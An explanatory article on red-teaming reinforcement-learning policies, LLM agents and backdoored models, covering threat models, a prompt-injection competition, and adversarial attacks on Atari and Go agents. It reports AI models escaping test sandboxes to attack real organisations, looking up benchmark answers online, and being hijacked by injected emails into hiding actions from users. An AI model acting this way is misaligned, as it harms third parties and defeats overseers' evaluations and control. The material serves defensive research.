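# Red-teaming reinforcement learning agents, LLM agents and backdoored models: how attacks are organised, published and checked for coverage

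## What does it mean to red-team an agent or a model?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before someone exploits them. The attackers usually work for the system's developer or have the developer's permission. In artificial intelligence, their targets include agents trained by reinforcement learning, agents that run on large language models, and models that may contain a hidden backdoor.

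Official definitions are broad. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which includes a glossary for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines red-teaming as a structured testing effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. The wording is close to that of a 2023 US presidential order. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) objected that the order did not specify which failures to look for, who should take part, with what resources, or what should happen to the findings. They compared six public exercises, on systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude, and found little agreement on any of these points. They concluded that treating red-teaming as an answer to every risk verges on security theatre.

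Computer security defines red-teaming more narrowly, as imitating a real adversary. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats that imitation as the defining feature. Microsoft's AI red team, however, also plays ordinary users who run into trouble by accident, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of how a chatbot answers a person in distress. That test is worth running, but it involves no adversary. The narrower definition suits policies, tool-using assistants and backdoored models better, because in each case somebody wants the system to fail.

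### Benchmarks and penetration tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way to score them. Everyone runs the same items, which makes models easy to compare, but the items cover only harms that somebody has already thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could talk people into a scam, which falls outside such a set. They got the model to accept the task, supplied it with persuasion tactics and connected it to speech recognition and speech synthesis, producing a proof of concept for an automated telephone scammer. They would have learned very little about this ability from the model's score on a list of harmful questions. In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) compare benchmarking to rerunning existing software tests, and red-teaming to discovering bugs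 and writing new tests for them.

Red-teaming and benchmarking overlap. A red team's findings can later become benchmark items, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that teams increasingly use red-teaming to produce numbers as well as discoveries. A team that uses a fixed set of attacks and reports a percentage has more or less built a benchmark. A useful way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the attackers may change what they try after seeing how the target responds.

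Penetration testing is more closely related to red-teaming. NIST's glossary page for *penetration testing* lists seven definitions, several of which describe assessors who try, under set constraints, to circumvent or defeat a system's security features. Feffer and colleagues report a distinction from the security literature, in which red-teaming models an adversary and maps the vulnerabilities open to that adversary, while penetration testers actively search for holes in a computer system. The distinction seems slight, since one of the seven NIST definitions also has evaluators mimic real-world attacks.

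The failures themselves differ more clearly. A penetration tester looks for a way past a security feature, but a game-playing policy that fails against a strange but legal opening has no such feature to get past. Ordinary software faults also tend to reproduce reliably, and programmers can often fix them with a small change to the code. A model's output, however, can vary between runs, and its developers often cannot explain why it failed. Many of the best-known weaknesses in models also have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues point to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that an image classifier gets them wrong. They say that more than a decade of study has brought little progress on robustness.

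Real attackers have no reason to respect the distinction. One Microsoft operation found that a generative AI application for processing video used an outdated version of a common media library, which let a malicious video file reach internal resources. Any penetration tester would recognise that flaw. Sinha and colleagues reviewed 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, and conclude that AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported steps such as scanning or planning before the engagement. The opposing view is that AI differs in kind from other software and that security procedure would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. The argument for merging the two is strong for an email assistant, which is surrounded by ordinary software, but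 much weaker for a program that plays a board game.

### Three targets

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts in an environment, receives a reward signal, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The result is a policy, the rule that the agent uses to turn what it observes into an action, usually a neural network. If a policy plays a two-player board game at a high level, an attacker can red-team it without changing its code by playing as the opponent and searching for a sequence of legal moves that makes it lose, even if the same moves would fail against a decent human player.

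An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a browser, a shell or email. Vassilev and colleagues describe a loop in which the surrounding software, or harness, prompts the model, extracts a tool call from its answer, runs the call and puts the result into the next prompt. An email assistant is vulnerable at the last step, because opening the newest message puts a stranger's text into the same prompt as the owner's instructions.

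Prompt injection exploits this mixture of trusted and untrusted text. The injection is direct when the user types it, and indirect when an attacker plants it in material that the agent will read. A jailbreak, by contrast, is the user's own attempt to get round the restrictions on a model's output. In an example of indirect injection from Bullwinkel and colleagues, a scammer hides an instruction in an email, and an assistant that should only summarise the inbox shows its owner a malicious link. Vassilev and colleagues mention a worse outcome, in which the assistant forwards private mail to the attacker.

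A company might download a backdoored image classifier from a public repository. The classifier labels photographs correctly until a small white square appears in the picture, and then it returns whatever label the attacker chose. The hidden behaviour is the backdoor and the white square is its trigger; in other models the trigger may be a phrase or a whole situation. Vassilev and colleagues note that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users would notice that something was wrong. Routine testing is also unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because an ordinary test set will almost never contain the trigger, and engineers cannot audit a network's weights the way they can often audit source code.

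The red team plays the attacker against the game-playing policy or the email assistant. With the downloaded model, it has to look for a backdoor that someone else may already have planted. Researchers therefore also plant backdoors themselves, so that they can check a search method's results against a known answer.

### The threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources, and when the attack takes place. A claim to have broken an agent means little without one, because almost any system fails against an attacker with enough access.

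Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into four groups: making a system unavailable, making it perform incorrectly, extracting private information, and, for generative models, getting past restrictions on misuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with a harm that could plausibly occur in the real world and work backwards to the ways it could happen.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system they attack. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, while a white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as an LLM agent's standing instructions or its list of tools. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, and Vassilev and colleagues defend it as a way to test against the worst case. It may matter less than expected for attacks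 on LLM agents. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* and found that most attacks on agents succeed with only black-box access. Microsoft's testers likewise report that simple handmade techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better.

The point of access is whatever the attacker can alter. For an LLM agent, Shahriar and colleagues list the agent's memory, the content it retrieves, the tools it calls and the messages it exchanges with other agents. Verma and colleagues rank entry points by the depth of access they require. They argue that anyone can type into an application, while attacks on training more likely need an insider or a state-level actor. This ranking is slightly too simple, because developers train large models on text from the open internet and, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, outsiders can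 tamper with some of that text.

An attack may take place during training, during use, or both. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants the behaviour during training and supplies the trigger during use.

Budget covers queries, computing power, money, time and expertise. Feffer and colleagues want testers to state in every exercise whether their resources realistically match those of the adversary. In one exercise they studied, some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. A larger budget might have changed which harms they found as well as how many. Budget also matters to defenders because no one can promise a system that never fails. The practical aim, as Bullwinkel and colleagues put it, is to make a successful attack cost more than it is worth.

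The table fills in these parts for the three examples. Each row is one plausible threat model among many.

| Target | Goal | Knowledge | Point of access | Time of attack | Budget | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-playing policy | Make it play badly | Black-box: its moves | The opponent's moves | Use | Practice games against it | Lost reward or a lost game |
| Email assistant with tools | Obtain private mail | Black-box, perhaps the list of tools | An email it will read | Use | Messages sent before someone notices | A forbidden action, such as forwarding mail |
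| Downloaded model with a hidden trigger | Control its output on demand | White-box: the attacker trained or altered it | Training data or weights, then the input | Training, then use | Poisoned examples and computing power | Triggered behaviour, with clean performance intact |

The last column doesn't show all the work involved. The rules of a board game already determine the score, but for the email assistant somebody has to decide which actions are forbidden and write a check that detects them. The backdoor needs two measurements, one with the trigger present and one without. The second gives clean performance, meaning how well the model does its ordinary task. Clean performance matters because the company that downloaded the model would soon stop using it if it misbehaved all the time.

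Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. A scenario is a test case with a legitimate task, an attacker's goal, a place the attacker controls and a check for success. The ASR depends heavily on that check. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024) note in *Against The Achilles' Heel* that some studies of language models check for stock refusal phrases, while others have a second language model judge the answer.

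An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the target or its defence. Such attacks matter because new defences often look powerful against known attacks but then fail against unforeseen ones. Vassilev and colleagues therefore want the inventors of a defence to try to break it themselves.

Coverage is the share of a stated list of attack types, targets or situations that a campaign has tested, or in which it has succeeded. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says current practice mainly aims for a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". Nobody has a complete list of what that surface contains, so every coverage figure depends on the list somebody chose.

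### A short history

The term comes from the US military, which in the 1960s used a "red team" to model the Soviet Union's behaviour against a "blue team" that represented the United States. Computer security later adopted it. From 2017 researchers published attacks on reinforcement learning policies, and in 2018 *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* proposed red-team exercises for AI and named adversarial machine learning as one of two areas especially suited to them. Microsoft set up its AI red team the same year, at first to look for conventional security holes and ways to evade classical machine-learning models. Chat models became the main target from 2022. Anthropic had crowdworkers attack an early version of Claude, a project that led to a public dataset of 38,961 attacks, and DeepMind used language models to attack its own model, Gopher. Red-teaming extended to tool-using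 agents as companies began to connect chat models to databases, software and outside documents. Microsoft dates its own shift to Bing Chat in February 2023. In March 2025 Vassilev and colleagues still described security research on agents as in its early stages.

Work on reinforcement learning policies, on language models and their agents, and on backdoors developed largely separately. The scope of recent surveys is weak evidence of this. Lin and colleagues cover 129 papers on prompt attacks against language and vision-language models, and Shahriar and colleagues define an agent as a system with a large language model at its core, so both surveys exclude game-playing policies. But Verma and colleagues place backdoors and jailbreaks in a single taxonomy, and the NIST glossary defines terms for all three fields. Whether the three form one research programme depends less on shared vocabulary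 than on whether methods carry over from one target to another and whether researchers in one field build on results from the others.

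## Who does the testing, and how is a campaign run?

A red-teaming campaign tests a particular model, system or area of concern, within a limited scope. Most public accounts of how campaigns are run come from companies that test language models and agents. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes four steps: choosing the testers, choosing the version they will test, preparing their instructions and tools, and turning the results into repeatable evaluations. Security firms also set written rules of engagement, and companies that have to keep a product running also fix the problems found and retest.

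### From scope to retest

Planning starts with the threat model. Ahmad and colleagues recommend pairing each area of testing with a question about what could go wrong, for whom, and who would cause it. OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities, because they have seen the early evaluation results, and outside experts then refine or broaden the list. Priorities for GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, while those for the image generator DALL-E 3 were misleading pictures and bias. Feffer and colleagues also want planners to set a threshold of acceptable risk before anyone starts, because otherwise it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever the testers found was tolerable.

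The planners also choose which version of the model to test. An early snapshot without safeguards gives a first look at the model's abilities, but it is awkward to use and the findings may be out of date by release. The released product has all its safeguards, including action against abusive accounts, but the public is already using it. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) notes that testers may see several versions during one campaign.

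Rules of engagement set out what the testers may do. Writing on Mondaq, a site for articles by professional firms, one hired team lists what these rules cover: the test accounts, the operating environment, the data that testers may open, forbidden actions, conditions for stopping, and a way to report urgent findings. In one engagement, the team used only the chat window of a consumer assistant to take full control of the assistant's backend environment. It then got the assistant to write a plan for attacking that environment further, and treated this as the finding without carrying the plan out.

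Testers may then attack the system through a programming interface, which suits large numbers of automated attempts, or through the ordinary product, which shows what users will encounter. OpenAI usually asks them to record each prompt with the model's output, the type of problem, a severity rating and their reasons for it. Ahmad and colleagues expect this format to need extending for agents, because a single prompt and answer leave out the tool calls in between.

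To triage findings, Google staff reproduce each new vulnerability, check it for duplicates, classify its technique and impact, and assign it to someone to fix (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). Some findings aren't covered by any existing rule. For example, when testers found that GPT-4o sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice, OpenAI had to work out what the model should do instead, then build safeguards and a test for it.

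Google can change a setting quickly, for instance to make the software ask the user before it acts. Retraining a filter or the Gemini model takes longer. To retest after a repair, Google generates variants of the known attacks, keeps some of them out of the training data, and runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without the new defence. This is a sound way to measure one repair, but it does not show how well the defence would work against a kind of attack that nobody has catalogued. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but he gives no figures.

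### The people who test

Organisers differ in what they can see, why they do the work and how much they depend on the developer. The table shows the usual pattern, though every row has exceptions.

| Organiser | Access | Incentive | Independence from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Internal settings and unreleased versions | A safer product, on the employer's schedule | Low |
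| Invited outside experts | Versions that the developer provides | Payment, early access, a say in the product | Partial, since the developer picks them |
| Government institutes | By agreement, sometimes with safeguards off | Public safety | High, but access depends on cooperation |
| Contractors | Set by the contract | Fees and repeat business | Partial |
| Academic groups | Mostly public interfaces and open models | Publication | High |
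| Bug bounty hunters | Released products, sometimes previews | A reward for each valid finding | High, but the developer decides what is valid |

*Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of assessments by NVIDIA's internal red team, covering agents from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. The agents the team managed to exploit usually had the same four faults: no control over who could use the agent, tools that could run arbitrary code, no limits on outgoing network connections, and passwords or keys that the agent could read in plain text. Several agents held one employee's credentials and would answer anyone on the internal network.

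The most common defence was an instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model to check its inputs or outputs. The testers reliably got past both. Controls outside the model worked better. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test, and limits on outgoing connections forced the team to work through the agent itself, which was slower and less dependable. Even then, the testers could often get credentials out through the chat. NVIDIA does not publish the number of agents or a success rate, so readers cannot tell how common each fault is. Ordinary penetration testers also look for all four faults.

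An internal team can also get problems fixed because it knows the engineers, but it is less well placed to recommend that its employer cancel a release. Feffer and colleagues point out that outside teams may be readier to recommend drastic measures but usually cannot impose them.

OpenAI has invited outside experts to test its models since DALL-E 2 in 2022, partly to reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. These experts also have knowledge that its staff lack, such as of regional politics or laboratory safety. However, Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that early access to the models can give the experts an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

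Academic groups choose their own questions, and their choices are also biased. Of the 104 research papers on red-teaming and related attacks that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nobody would accept, such as leaking private data. Bug bounties are biased towards successful attacks. Google pays outside researchers for new attacks and invites some of them to live events to try unreleased features, but bounty hunters have little reason to write up failed attempts.

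Some outside bodies check the developer's evidence as well as its model. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Government institutes have tested models themselves and helped others do so. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) advised on a large public competition that involved several of these kinds of organiser.

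### A public competition on indirect prompt injection

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a three-week competition run by Gray Swan AI, a security company, with a prize pool of $40,000. The 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attacks succeeded.

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controlled a marketing email in the inbox and had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, then leave that message out of its summary.

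In nearly all the scenarios, the attacker also had to hide the agent's harmful action from the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply for signs of the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply passed the second check in only around half of those.

Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is more than real attackers usually know. The organisers also asked companies to switch off the separate filters that often protect their models. But each attack got only one turn, so participants couldn't follow up on the agent's response. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, but that seems too strong. The rate averages over all participants, including beginners,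 and a skilled attacker might do much better.

The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was about 3.2% across all models. Attacks succeeded most often against tool-using agents (4.8%), followed by computer-use agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). The organisers built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real coding sessions, and they suspect that this made the scenarios look more like the models' safety training.

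Even a 0.5% success rate matters if an attacker can try many times. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, about 140 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. In practice the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The organisers left the remaining four scenarios out of these figures because they belonged to a trial round. Participants also kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate until the end, so there is no sign that they had run out of attacks that worked.

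The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others to see whether the attacks transferred between models. Of these, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba. The 44 attacks that had originally worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5.

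Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks on the strongest models exploit weaknesses in how language models follow instructions generally. The results also fit another explanation, that only the most skilled participants could beat Opus 4.5 and that they wrote better attacks. Skill certainly varied, since one person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest family of near-identical texts, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation. That family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The reruns are also somewhat noisy, because an attack that had worked once on a model did not always work on it again.

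More capable models were only slightly harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same on the test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than capability. Among Anthropic's models, the larger ones did better, with attack success rates of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3% from the most capable to the least.

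Anthropic proposed the competition and helped to sponsor it, and its models performed best, so readers may reasonably suspect bias. The design gives some protection, because participants saw random names instead of the models' real ones, and most models drew a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160. A larger limitation is that the scenarios relied largely on simulated tools and mock websites, so the competition could not have found most of the faults that NVIDIA's team saw in working systems. The advantage of simulation was that a hijacked agent could not damage a real inbox.

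### Why isolation is part of the method

An agent under test can act on anything it can reach. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

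In these tests, each model played the attacker in a capture-the-flag exercise, where it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The contractor Irregular supplied the environments. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

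Other weaknesses in the set-up added to the problem. The prompt put no limits on where the model could look. One fictional company shared its name with a real website, and when the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it targeted the real site instead. The models also ran without the filters used in Anthropic's public products, because the aim was to measure their full ability. Anthropic says that checking the network paths beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have exposed the problem sooner. The problem went unnoticed for months, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

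Irregular also tested models for Meta and OpenAI. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, reports that a Meta model reached the internet during one of its tests and exploited a weakness in an outside company's service. Irregular traced this to the same fault. In OpenAI's case, according to its own account quoted by Willison (2026), a fictional target again had the same name as a real domain. Three competing developers had therefore relied on one contractor's configuration. Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor.

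Isolating the test environment protects bystanders and also makes scores more reliable, because a model's score may partly measure how well it searches for the answers if it can reach them online. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication on security and legal technology, describes a test in which an overly broad list of permitted sites let Moonshot's Kimi K3 fetch benchmark answers from the code-sharing site GitHub. NIST reports that another evaluator, Scale AI, caught models looking up answers online, and that their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks.

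False information in the prompt also makes the model's behaviour hard to interpret. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, since the models had apparently mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It later withdrew that interpretation. When its researchers replayed part of one run and made it clearer that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

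Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new practices for outside testers. By default, the test environment should connect to nothing except the model's interface, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. They should also check that the exercise is solvable, because an agent that cannot reach its target tends to look elsewhere. The prompt should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no access. A live monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds.

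These rules would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular, but they leave open how to run a test that needs the internet. UK AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 live internet access in a cybersecurity test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. Cutting off internet access makes a test safer but less like the conditions in which people use agents.

### The charge of security theatre

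Feffer and colleagues doubt that red-teaming can assure anyone that a system is safe, because its definitions are so loose. A company could meet a requirement to "red-team" its product with an afternoon of casual prompting or with six months of expert work. The six exercises the researchers compared add to that doubt. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Specific examples of that behaviour were published for only three. Developers often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether they had dealt with the risks.

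They still see some value in red-teaming, because in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. To improve it, they propose a list of questions to answer before, during and after the exercise, such as which version is being tested, what counts as success and who is responsible for repairs.

Later practice answers some of these questions. Dziemian and colleagues state their threat model, the number of participants and attempts, and the exact test for success, so readers know what an 8.5% success rate measures. Google checks repairs directly by comparing attacks with and without a defence, although the public cannot see the numbers. METR has access to unredacted material, so it can judge from outside the company whether the developer's conclusions follow from its evidence. Anthropic's rules for testers make some good practices a condition of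 access, but the company adopted them only after its models had broken into other organisations.

It is still unclear what a developer must do after a bad result. The competition had no pass mark, and no company had to change or withdraw a model because of its published results. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, concede that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way to hold developers accountable for the risks that testers find.

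## How are reinforcement learning agents attacked?

An attacker who controls some of what a policy observes can often make it act badly. Early attacks altered the observations directly, for example by changing pixels on a game's screen. Later attacks used another player in the same environment, whose legal moves produce the harmful observations. Unlike a backdoor attack, neither kind requires anyone to tamper with the policy beforehand.

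### Perturbed observations

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, took a standard attack on image classifiers and applied it to agents that play video games. The attacker adds a perturbation η to the observation x, and no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε:

x′ = x + η, with |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

To choose η, the attacker needs a measure of harm, called a loss. For a classifier, the loss measures how far the output is from the correct label. A game has no correct label for each frame, so Huang and colleagues assumed that a well-trained policy's most probable action is the right one. Their loss J rises as the probability of that action falls.

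The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise J. The attacker then moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights and y is the probabilities it gives to the possible actions. If J were a linear function of the pixels, this would be the best perturbation within the limit. Neural networks are not linear, but they are often close enough to linear over short distances for the step to work. The step needs only one gradient calculation per frame. The networks in this experiment took in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and many tiny changes that push the output in the same direction can add up to a different action.

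Huang and colleagues attacked policies for the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the policies with DQN, which estimates the long-term value of each action and picks the action with the highest, and with TRPO and A3C, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The attack lowered scores for every game and algorithm, and DQN's policies were the most vulnerable. In many cases an ε of 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. Scores fell furthest when the attacker could concentrate the same total change on a few pixels. In Pong, this version of the attack added a fake ball below the real one.

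Storing the picture in the usual 256 brightness levels would erase a change of 0.001, so the attacker would have to alter the network's numerical input directly instead of the screen. The larger perturbations do not have this problem.

An attacker does not always need the target's weights. Huang and colleagues also trained a separate policy on the same game, calculated perturbations for that policy, and used them on the target. These perturbations were less effective than ones calculated from the target's weights, and least effective when the two policies had been trained with different algorithms, but they still lowered scores substantially in most games.

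*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) found that an agent playing Pong was more vulnerable to gradient-based perturbations than to random noise. Noise of up to 0.02 hardly affected the agent, while the gradient attack succeeded at 0.001.

### Choosing when to strike

An attack on an image classifier targets one decision, and any wrong label counts as a success. An agent makes a long series of decisions, and many wrong actions do not lower its score. In Pong, for example, the agent can move its paddle the wrong way without losing a point while the ball is at the far side of the screen. The attacker can choose whether to attack at each step, so an episode of L steps allows 2^L possible plans, which is more than 10^30 for 100 steps.

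Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced this impossible search with a simple rule. At each state s they compared the probabilities of the policy's most and least preferred actions:

c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

The attacker strikes only when c(s) exceeds a threshold, because at low values the policy is nearly indifferent between actions and a mistake probably won't matter. Each perturbation pushes the policy towards its least preferred action. Across five Atari games, this timed attack reduced rewards as much as attacking every frame did, with about a quarter as many strikes, which also gives a monitor fewer chances to detect the attack.

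Kos and Song attacked an agent only when its own estimate of the reward it was about to collect was high. This took about 120 attacks per episode and did far more damage than attacking every tenth frame, which took about 125. The timing depends on a number from inside the agent, so an outsider would have to estimate it.

An attacker can also try to steer the agent to a chosen state. Lin and colleagues trained a model to predict future video frames from a sequence of actions. Their attack samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted endings are closest to the chosen state, and repeats the search around those. It then perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action in the best sequence, observes the result and searches again. The attack brought the agent to the chosen state more than 70% of the time.

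Because the damage accumulates over an episode, Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, argues that attackers should minimise the agent's expected total reward instead of just causing wrong actions. Attack and defence then become two halves of one problem:

max over θ of [ min over δ of E( Σ γᵗ rₜ ) ]

The attacker chooses the perturbations δ to minimise the expected reward, and the developer chooses the weights θ to maximise that minimum. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Solving the attacker's minimisation exactly is impractical, so Wang uses a shortcut that perturbs one frame at a time and needs only the policy. The shortcut is exact only if the policy is already optimal and its action probabilities depend on the values of the actions in a particular way.

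In tests on three Atari games, attacks almost disabled policies that had been trained in the ordinary way, but random noise did not. Training under attack gave good protection in Boxing, but in Space Invaders, a harder game, Wang's attack still lowered the scores of defended policies considerably.

### Turning the opponent into part of the environment

Most attackers cannot edit another agent's observations. For example, a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot add noise to its camera image. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues asked whether an attacker could succeed just by acting in a shared environment.

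In a two-player game with state s, the attacker chooses action a and the target chooses action b. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b), and the attacker receives a reward R that depends on both actions. Such a game is normally difficult because each player may adapt to the other.

Now freeze the target's policy π. Its action still varies, but the probability of each action depends only on the state. The attacker can therefore average over the target's possible actions:

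T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The new rule T′ depends only on the state and the attacker's action, because the target is now part of the environment. The target's action also affects the attacker's reward, so the new reward R′ treats that effect as part of the environment too. This leaves an ordinary single-agent problem, in which the attacker seeks a policy that maximises its own discounted total reward, Σ γᵗ R′ₜ.

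The attacker doesn't know π and so cannot calculate T′, but reinforcement learning doesn't require knowing T′. The attacker can play the target repeatedly and let a standard algorithm learn from wins and losses. The derivation doesn't strictly hold for a target with a memory, because the memory is then part of the state and the attacker cannot see it. Most targets in the experiments had a memory, and the method often worked anyway.

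Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained through self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against versions of itself. That training took between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The attacking agents trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many.

In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of games, so seeing an unfamiliar opponent was not enough to make the runner fail.

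Gleave and colleagues masked the blocker's position in the runner's observations by replacing it with a fixed value. The masked runner beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games, but it did worse against an ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. This is strong evidence that the adversary had won by influencing the runner's observations, since good physical blocking would also have worked against a masked runner.

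The attack was less reliable in other games. In sumo between humanoid robots, an adversary that fell over would lose at once, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. In 88% of matches, one target fell over while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches, fewer than ordinary opponents did. The attack did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that targets are harder to attack when they observe fewer numbers about their opponent, and these targets observed 15 instead of 24. But the robots' bodies were also different, and four-legged robots are probably harder to topple than two-legged ones.

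The researchers also tried to repair the runner by training it further against the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then froze the repaired runner and trained a new adversary against it from scratch. The new adversary won at least as often as the old one had, but it did so by lying down where the runner would trip over it. The repair may therefore have removed the original confusion while leaving the runner open to a more physical attack.

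### The attack on KataGo

The robots were not especially good at their games, and stronger policies might have had fewer weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones and capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo uses a network to propose moves and estimate its chance of winning, and improves these estimates by searching possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

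Wang and colleagues had grey-box access to KataGo, meaning they could run its network on any position but could not use its weights. They froze KataGo and trained an adversary against it. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full-strength program and learn slowly, so they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved. The adversary also searched ahead, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

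Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Training it used only 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which let it end the game while it was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule restricting when KataGo may pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

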